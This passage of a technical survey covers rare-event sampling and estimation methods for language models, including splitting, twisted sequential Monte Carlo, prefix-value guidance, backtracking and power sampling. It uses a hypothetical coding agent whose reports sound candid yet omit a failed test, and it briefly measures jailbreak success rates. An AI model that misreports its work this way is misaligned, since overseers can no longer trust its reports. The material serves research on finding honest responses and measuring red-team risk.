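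The toxicity score worked well for simply finding a toxic story. At least one turned up in 94% of runs, and plain sampling would need about 230,000 draws for the same chance, 16 times as many as splitting used. The best grouping succeeded in 97% of runs, and plain sampling would need about 20 times as many draws to match it. Splitting can therefore be much more useful for finding a rare response than for measuring its probability, and a developer looking for one good response should judge a progress score by how often its runs succeed.

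The exact gains are uncertain. The million plain draws contained only about 13 toxic stories, so the reference value of p has a relative error of about 28%. The table covers 40 runs on one opening, and a few large estimates can dominate the standard deviation. The researchers also tried many combinations of layer and switching point, and the best of many noisy results usually overstates the true gain.

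They also tested jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. On three kinds of harmful request, the combined grouping was off by 14% to 26% on average, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' importance sampling. But the harmful responses had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, which plain sampling can measure with a few thousand draws, so these results are weak evidence about much rarer responses.

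Weighted-ensemble samples can also remain useful when the definition of the target event changes. On a story about a rhinoceros, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event almost seven times as common. The old weighted-ensemble samples still gave average estimates within about 2% of the plain-sampling value when the grouping had used internal values. Samples from two methods that alter the model's probabilities gave estimates about 60% too low, because those methods had concentrated on the original event. A developer who revises the definition of an honest report could reuse weighted-ensemble samples in the same way.

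Grouping by internal values requires access to the network. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* instead uses adaptive levels of increasing severity for models whose internals the tester can't see.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu work without text in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They use Wu and Hilton's test, which is to estimate how often small transformers output a particular token on random prompts, for tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5.

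Each sample in their method is an activation, the 512 numbers that the network holds just before it computes its token scores. The progress score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. When the progress score reaches zero, the target becomes the most probable token and the network outputs it. The progress score changes smoothly with the activation, so adaptive splitting can use as many levels as it needs.

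The researchers first recorded 65,536 activations from ordinary random prompts and fitted a distribution that allows for occasional extreme values. They then ran adaptive splitting with 2,000 activations, keeping about the top 40% at each level. Between levels, they moved each copy up to 900 times in small random steps that favoured typical activations. Reaching a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 levels, or about 40 million moves, although each move requires running only the last stage of the network.

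With fresh samples at each level, this set-up would have a relative error of about 13% at a probability of 10^-9, but the real errors were much larger. For both this method and the best earlier extrapolation method, the errors varied from token to token by between 0.6 and 3.1 orders of magnitude. Repeated runs on the same token differed far less, so sampling noise can't explain most of the variation. Parulekar and Liu traced some of the worst underestimates to the fitted distribution, which treats the 512 numbers as independent after rescaling them. In those cases, the method was estimating the tail of a distribution that differed from the network's real one.

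Splitting still compared well with the alternatives. Importance sampling over prompts often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no prompt that triggered them. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the best extrapolation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the extrapolation method did better because it tended to overestimate. Someone checking for dangerous outputs might prefer that bias, but in a search for good responses, overestimates could encourage long sampling runs with little chance of success.

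The search moves freely among lists of numbers, so it may find an activation that produces the target token but that no sequence of tokens would give the network. If such a sequence does exist, finding it takes a separate search that may be as hard as the original one. The method can therefore help a developer decide whether a rare output is worth looking for, but it doesn't supply a prompt or response to use or train on.

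### Extinction, shared ancestors and false progress

The simplest form of splitting makes a fixed number of copies of each survivor at every level, so the population can grow too large or die out. Suppose the program makes ten copies of each survivor, which would keep the population steady if one in ten passed. If two in ten pass, the population doubles at each level and is about a million times larger after 20 levels. If only one in 20 passes, it halves each time and soon dies out. Dean and Dupuis prove that the population stays manageable only if the progress score satisfies a condition that, roughly, stops the program from making copies faster than the levels remove samples.

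A fixed population size keeps the number of samples from exploding, but all the samples can still fail at the same level. With 100 samples and a level that one in a thousand passes, about 90% of runs end there. Adaptive levels help because the program lowers the next level until enough samples reach it. They can't help once the responses are complete and none of the survivors is good. A run that dies out gives an estimate of zero, and an average over several runs has to include those zeros. If nine runs in ten die out, omitting them makes the average ten times too high.

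Even a run that works well loses most of its early variety. Suppose that 1,000 samples go through six levels, the top tenth pass each time, and the program copies every survivor ten times. If all the survivors at a level have the same chance of passing the next one, the 100 samples that reach the end descend from only about 29 of the original 1,000. When the samples are partly written responses, those with a shared ancestor begin with the same words. For training, 100 good responses with only a handful of openings are less useful than 100 independent ones.

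Shared ancestors also make the estimate unreliable when the progress score misses an early difference that decides the outcome. Suppose a coding agent can disclose a failed test only if it reruns the test early, but the score measures how candid the report sounds. Of 1,000 unfinished attempts, 100 sound candid enough to pass the first level, and each of those has a 1% chance of having rerun the test. In 37% of splitting runs, none of the 100 has rerun it, so none of their copies can disclose the failure. The first pass rate still looks normal in these runs, and the score may keep rising through several more levels as the agent writes increasingly frank reports that omit the failed test.

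Simonnet and Rolland's *Computing rare events* describes a similar problem in physics, where the choice of progress measure becomes critical when a system moves in more than one dimension and the random disturbances are weak. A particle moving along a line must pass every point on the way to its destination, so distance covered is a natural measure of progress. With more dimensions, there are many routes, and a sample that looks close to the goal may be on one that doesn't reach it. Language models can also reach a good response by many routes, including some that look unpromising at first. A proof may begin with a long detour, and selecting for steady progress would remove it.

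Dean and Dupuis point out that no weight in splitting can exceed one, so a bad run can do only limited damage to an estimate. Importance weights have no such limit. But splitting can still miss an entire kind of good response in nearly every run, and the estimates are then close to each other but too low. Comparing runs that use different progress scores is a better check than repeating runs with the same score. According to *Adaptive multilevel splitting techniques*, the adaptive estimate is unbiased whatever the progress score, so large, persistent differences between the averages suggest that at least one score is making the program drop responses that would have turned out well.

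## Guiding generation with prefix values and step checkers

Suppose a combination lock has ten wheels of ten digits each and opens at only one setting. If it gives no feedback until all ten wheels are set, uniform random guessing takes 10^10 tries on average. If it clicks whenever a wheel reaches the right digit, someone can set the wheels one at a time, which takes ten guesses per wheel on average and about 100 for the whole lock.

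The click saves work because it exposes a wrong digit before the guesser moves on to the remaining wheels. A random setting still opens the lock with probability 10^-10. Similarly, for a fixed prompt, a method that builds responses from the base model's own samples can beat 1/p draws only if something indicates which unfinished responses are worth continuing. That information may come from a step checker, a trained network or the model's own probabilities, and a good algorithm can use it more efficiently but can't create it.

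### Sampling exactly with the right values

The ideal guide is the prefix value v, the chance that the base model will turn an unfinished response into a good one. Before the first token, v equals p. After the last token, v is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. A program can use these values to reweight each choice of token:

new probability of y_t = π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) × v(y_≤t) / v(y_<t)

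Here y_<t is the text so far and y_≤t is the text with the new token added. The new probabilities add up to one because a prefix value is the average of the values that the next token can lead to.

The probability of a whole response is the product of these terms. Every intermediate value appears once above the line and once below it, so all of them cancel except the last and the first:

π_ref(y | x) × v(finished response) / p

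Guided generation produces y with probability π_ref(y | x)/p if y is good and 0 if it is bad, which is the base model's distribution conditioned on success. A single pass therefore always produces a good response, however small p is.

Suppose the base model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and the prefix values are 0.001 for A and 0.5 for B. Then p is 0.0009 + 0.05, or about 5.1%. The reweighted model starts with B 98% of the time, compared with 10% for the base model.

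Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, call this method action-level rejection sampling, because a program can draw a candidate for the next step and accept or reject it based on the candidate's value. As with the multi-turn version of SpannerSampling, the amount of computation depends on the largest density ratio for a single step, not the ratio for the whole response.

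Prefix values are hard to estimate. Sampling from a prefix with value v takes about 1/v continuations to produce one success, so at the start of a response it takes as many samples as the original search. Developers therefore usually train a network on many base-model responses to predict the final outcome from a prefix. This works only if some of those responses succeed. Otherwise the information has to come from elsewhere, such as easier prompts or people who label steps. A network trained on planted faults might learn that an agent that has just rerun a failing test is more likely to disclose the failure.

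### How small errors compound

Learned values are never exact, and a long response uses hundreds of them. Rohatgi and colleagues show how the errors accumulate using random strings of the letters a, b and c, where a string is good if it contains no c. Suppose the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is an a, and correct otherwise. The guided sampler then picks a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. A string of 1,000 letters will have about 524 a's, and only about 7% of correctly sampled strings have at least that many. The error in the distribution grows with the square root of the length.

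Every string in this example still avoids c, so the error is harmless to someone who needs only one good response, but it matters for estimating p or for training on a representative set of good responses. Other errors do cause failures. If a guide allows a fatal mistake at 1% of steps, only 0.7% of 500-step responses will avoid one.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) works out how accurate the values need to be. A correct value equals the average of the values one step later. An estimate's Bellman error is the largest factor, 1 + ε, by which it misses that average. If a sampler picks each of T steps in proportion to the estimates, the probability of any set of responses is off by at most 2Tε. For 1,000 steps, this bound guarantees nothing unless ε is below 0.05%.

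More elaborate algorithms can tolerate larger errors, but only up to a point. Zhu and Lu consider any algorithm that can sample next steps from the base model and request the score of any prefix. In the worst case, its running time must grow at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). With T = 1,000 steps and an error of ε = 10%, this bound is about 4 × 10^27. With an error of 0.1%, it is about 2. The error per step therefore has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T, or the running time becomes exponential again.

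Guidance also depends on which prefixes have accurate values. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a small average error on prefixes sampled from the base model isn't enough to give any efficient algorithm a useful guarantee. As with reward models, good responses that the base model rarely produces barely affect that average. The paper's guarantees instead assume that the values are accurate on prefixes of the target policy's responses, and developers can seldom sample those responses.

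Errors don't compound if the estimates are the exact prefix values for a slightly different goal. The sampler then meets that other goal exactly, so the only error in the result comes from the difference between the two goals. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this may explain why values derived indirectly from a trained model have sometimes guided generation better than values learned by direct prediction.

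### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial responses, called particles, in parallel. It copies or drops them, much as splitting does, but uses importance weights to set the number of copies. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) guide the particles with a learned function called a twist, which estimates the prefix value up to a constant factor. The method needs the base model's probabilities, a score for finished responses, a trained twist and a choice of K, the number of particles.

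1. Extend each particle by one token drawn from a proposal distribution, which may be the base model.
2. Compute the particle's weight, which is the token's base probability divided by its probability under the proposal, times the new twist divided by the old one.
3. Draw K particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and continue from those.
4. At the last token, use the real score in place of the twist.

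As in splitting, the product of the average weights from all the steps is an unbiased estimate of p, no matter how bad the guide is. As K grows, the distribution of a particle picked at the end approaches the base model's distribution conditioned on success.

Zhao and colleagues train the twist contrastively, raising its value on prefixes of responses from the target distribution and lowering it on prefixes that the current twist favours too much. When target responses are too rare to collect, they train on the sampler's own output, weighted by the real score.

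A test of the method used a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories and aimed to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. The base model can need hundreds of thousands of draws to write one, and plain importance sampling with the base model as the proposal generally found none. Using learned twists to decide which of the base model's particles to copy or drop eventually gave accurate estimates. When the twists also guided the choice of each token, the estimates were accurate with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and copying and dropping then made no visible difference. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from what the twists had learned.

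The particle counts don't include the compute used to train the twists, and the main experiments compare the method with fine-tuning but not with best-of-N at equal compute. On a related toxic-story task, a model trained by reinforcement learning was slightly closer to the target in one direction of the KL divergence, and the twisted model was closer in the other. On filling in missing text, a fine-tuned model was closer in both directions. A good twist may therefore be about as useful as a good fine-tuned model, and it needs similar data.

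Zhu and Lu give sequential Monte Carlo a guarantee with an explicit number of particles. If no step changes the score by more than a factor L, and δ is the tolerated error in the output distribution, it is enough to have

K ≥ L^6 × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

For L = 2, T = 100, ε = 1% and δ = 0.1, this is about 12 million particles, far more than anyone runs in practice. The number grows only polynomially with length if ε shrinks as 1/T. The condition on L also excludes scores that drop to zero when a step makes success impossible.

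### Particles for mathematical reasoning

*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses particles with step scores from an existing process reward model instead of training a twist for each task. The language model adds one step to each particle's partial solution. The reward model scores the solution so far, and the program draws the next set of particles at random, favouring high scores. Beam search, a common alternative, always keeps the top-scoring partial solutions. Random selection gives a solution with a mediocre early score some chance to continue, which helps if the score was wrong.

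The method approximates the distribution that the step scores define, and the approximation improves with more particles. That distribution is not guaranteed to favour correct solutions. The table compares the method with best-of-N, using 64 generated solutions for each and the same 7-billion-parameter reward model. The AIME column counts solved problems out of 30.

| Base model | MATH-500, single answer | MATH-500, best-of-64 | MATH-500, 64 particles | AIME 2024, best-of-64 → particles |
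|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 59.6% | 1 → 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 74.4% | 3 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 85.4% | 4 → 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 6 → 7 |

The gains on MATH-500 are large for the general-purpose Llama models and modest for the models trained on mathematics. Puri and colleagues also report that a parallel form of beam search needed 4 to 16 times as many generations to match the particle method.

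The particle method uses more compute than best-of-N for the same number of generations, because it calls the reward model after every step instead of once per solution. For the smallest Llama model, the reward model is about seven times as large as the model writing the solutions, so much of the guidance comes from a network that is better at mathematics. The results are good evidence that step scores make better use of 64 attempts. But most MATH-500 problems have a fairly high p, so the results provide little evidence about responses with p near one in a million.

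Particle methods can keep a few high-scoring openings and drop the rest before the scores are reliable. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) proposes a variant designed to prevent this. The variant had the highest accuracy in most comparisons on four mathematics benchmarks, using a random subset of 128 problems from each.

### Backtracking

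A particle method can abandon a bad prefix only by dropping the whole particle, but a sampler can instead erase the latest step and try again. Suppose the lock clicks for a correct digit only after the guesser sets the next wheel. A guesser who goes back to the previous wheel when there is no click needs at most about 200 turns, while one who never goes back gets no help from the clicks and still needs 10^10 tries.

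Rohatgi and colleagues build this into an algorithm called VGB. It needs the base model's next-token probabilities and estimated prefix values, and ideally an exact check of the finished response. From the current prefix, the program can erase the last token or add a new one. It gives each move a weight:

- erasing the last token: the estimated value of the current prefix
- adding a token: the token's base probability × the estimated value of the longer prefix

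At each step the program stays put with probability one half and otherwise picks a move in proportion to these weights.

The weights make the program move equally often in each direction between any two neighbouring prefixes in the long run. A finished response has only one neighbour, the same text without its last token, so the program spends time at each finished response in proportion to the response's base probability times its final score. Errors in the earlier values cancel out, so they affect how long the program takes to reach this long-run behaviour but not which responses it eventually produces.

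If every estimated value is within a fixed factor of the truth and the final check is exact, VGB needs on the order of H³ steps to produce a response of H tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the earlier task with 100 choices, each right with probability 0.8, plain sampling needs about 4.9 billion complete responses on average, or 490 billion choices, while H³ is one million. VGB's step count also depends on unknown constants, and each step requires several value estimates, but the difference between the two methods grows exponentially with length.

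This is consistent with the exponential lower bound of Zhu and Lu, because the two results measure error differently. Rohatgi and colleagues require each value to be within a fixed factor of the true one, whereas Zhu and Lu only require neighbouring values to agree approximately. A disagreement of 10% at each of 1,000 steps can leave the earliest value wrong by a factor of 10^41, which backtracking can't repair.

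VGB's guarantee is weaker if the values are accurate only on average over the target policy's prefixes. VGB then covers most of the target policy's responses, with density ratios that grow linearly rather than exponentially with H, and a developer can run best-of-N on its output.

One experiment compared VGB with best-of-N applied to short blocks of text and with step-by-step rejection sampling, using the same number of requests to the base model for each method. The base model was a small network trained to complete strings of matched brackets, 80% of them square. In the test, it had to complete an opening of 16 round brackets, which is unlike its training data, and a value function was trained on 10,000 of its completions. Across many settings of each method, no setting of the other two beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct strings, though some beat it on one. The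 result therefore shows a better trade-off between the two measures, not a fixed saving in samples.

When writing test cases for a Python function, VGB reproduced the correct spread of lengths better than forward-only guidance did, with about equal variety. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that VGB's benefits mostly require extra computation. Backtracking is most worthwhile when a mistake becomes apparent only after a few more steps. This may happen in an agent's report, where a misleading sentence may become obvious only when the next one contradicts the test log.

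### Learnable Chernoff Baselines

Step-by-step rejection sampling can waste many draws even with perfect values, because it divides every weight by the same upper limit. If the weights at one point in a response never exceed 0.001 but the limit is 1, the program rejects at least 999 candidates in 1,000, even when all of them are equally good.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed limit with a learned one, called a baseline, that depends on the unfinished response. In the example, a baseline near 0.001 would let the program accept a typical candidate within a few draws. The method needs only samples of each step from the model, estimated values and the trained baseline. A setting δ controls how often a candidate's weight may exceed the baseline. The program always accepts candidates that exceed it, which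 slightly underweights the best ones. A Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often a random quantity is unusually large, determines how much margin to add.

Madhow and colleagues prove that the output stays close to that of exact step-by-step rejection sampling with the same values, with an error roughly proportional to δ. The baseline can't correct errors in the values. A separate bound for these errors multiplies the square root of the total squared error under the base model by e^(2B)/2, where rewards, divided by the strength of the KL penalty, range from −B to B. Raising a success rate from 0.1% to 50% requires e^(2B) to be at least 999, which makes this multiplier about 500, so the values must again be very accurate when the target is rare.

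The test closest to a rare event used a diffusion model, which refines noise in steps, to generate points in a plane. The rewarded region had a probability of about 0.001. The method made 5.5 times as many model calls as ordinary generation, while exact rejection sampling made 69 times as many. Best-of-N needed about seven times as many calls as the baseline method for a similar shift towards the reward. Both guided methods did not match the ideal distribution because the values were imperfect, but taking the best of three guided samples came close.

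The savings were smaller on LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked words over several rounds. The task was to write three sentences beginning with A, B and C, and each correct letter earned a third of the reward.

| Method | Average reward | Model calls relative to one ordinary response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.77 | 1 |
| Best of two | 0.89 | 2 |
| Learned baseline, moderate guidance | 0.89 | 1.21 |
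| Learned baseline, strong guidance | 0.92 | 1.59 |

These counts exclude the compute used once to train the values and the baseline. An unguided response already earned most of the reward, so this experiment, unlike the one on the plane, is about getting common successes with less compute.

### Guidance by the model's own likelihood

A base model's own probabilities may also contain useful guidance. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from the power distribution, which raises the base probability of each whole response to a power α and rescales:

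π_α(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^α / Z

With α above 1, this makes probable responses even more probable. The method requires no reward model, checker or training. It differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately, without accounting for later tokens.

Suppose opening A leads to one response with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, the power distribution gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it chooses A 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling squares each opening's total probability, giving weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so it chooses A only 31% of the time. The power distribution favours openings that lead to a high-probability response, so the model's likelihood serves as a prefix value.

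To sample from the power distribution, Karan and Du generate a response in blocks and, after each block, repeatedly regenerate the text from a random earlier position onward. Dorman and colleagues point out that this is directly analogous to their path sampling, with the response's own probability in place of the readability score. The method converges to the power distribution given enough steps, but the number needed may grow exponentially with the response's length. Karan and Du report single-answer accuracy close to reinforcement learning's on mathematics and higher on some other tasks, with more varied responses.

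A simple case shows when this can help. If every good response has probability g and every bad one has probability b, then

new odds of a good response = old odds × (g/b)^(α−1)

Papers that build on Karan and Du's work commonly sharpen with α = 4. If p is 10% and each good response is ten times as probable as each bad one, the odds rise a thousandfold and p becomes 99%. If p is 1% and each good response is a tenth as probable as each bad one, p falls to one in 100,000. Sharpening can still help when p is small, because good responses could be few but individually very probable. More often, rare good behaviour depends on an improbable step. If an honest report needs an opening with probability 10^-5 and is otherwise as predictable as a dishonest one, sharpening with α = 4 divides its odds by about 10^15.

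The evidence for power sampling is mixed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.75%, compared with 9.58% for standard sampling and 13.33% for greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.00%, the same as standard sampling and below greedy decoding's 11.11%. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is highly predictable, so a sampler that gives more weight to likely text tends to produce it.

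Other work has tried to reduce the computation that sampling requires. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates the model's confidence in the possible continuations of each candidate. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses particles and reports accuracy comparable to the original method while running 7 to 40 times faster.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that none of these samplers reaches the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. Two versions of a block can differ in probability by a factor of e^10 or more, so the original sampler almost always keeps the more probable one. In a 64-particle run of the particle method, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the finished responses descended from only six different prefixes.

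They then tried a simpler method that runs several low-temperature samples in parallel and periodically replaces the least probable ones with copies of the most probable. This reproduced most of the gains, so the benefit seems to come from selecting probable sequences. They also fine-tuned a model to match the power distribution much more closely than the samplers do. This model beat low-temperature sampling only when the base model was already reasonably well suited to the task.

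### Search with exact checkers

Computer-checked mathematics comes closest to giving a clear signal after each correct step. Lean, a widely used proof checker, lets a program submit a proof one step at a time. It either rejects the step or shows what remains to be proved. A rejected step therefore wastes only one draw from the model, rather than a whole proof.

But Lean only checks whether a step is valid, not how likely the model is to finish the proof from there, as a prefix value would. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, half of the model's suggestions are valid, and one valid suggestion in five keeps the proof on a workable route. Without feedback, the model writes a correct proof with probability 0.1^20, or 10^-20. Redrawing every invalid step raises this to 0.2^20, or about 10^-14, which is a million times higher but still too low for the search to be practical. With a guide that also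 recognised the workable steps, the model would need about 200 suggestions to finish the proof.

Breaking the theorem into lemmas can supply some of the missing information. If the 20 steps form four lemmas of five steps each, Lean can confirm each lemma separately. Each lemma takes about 3,100 attempts on average, so all four take about 12,500. But a person or model first has to state the right lemmas.

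Evolutionary program search applies the same idea to finished programs. The system runs each program, scores it, and puts some of the best ones into the prompt with a request for improvements. A mediocre program then serves as an unfinished version of a better one. If a solution needs ten successive improvements and the model finds each with probability 1%, the search takes about 1,000 programs, compared with about 10^20 if a single sample had to contain all ten. This works only if the score rises as improvements accumulate. If the first nine leave the score unchanged and only the tenth raises it, the system can't use the score to select programs that are nearly there.

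It is hard to infer a base probability from a successful search. A finished proof shows that the theorem is true, but not how many attempts failed. Even the total number of attempts isn't enough if the model saw error messages, earlier programs or proved lemmas, because each of these changes the prompt and therefore the chance of success. Estimating the base probability would take independent attempts by the same model from the original prompt.
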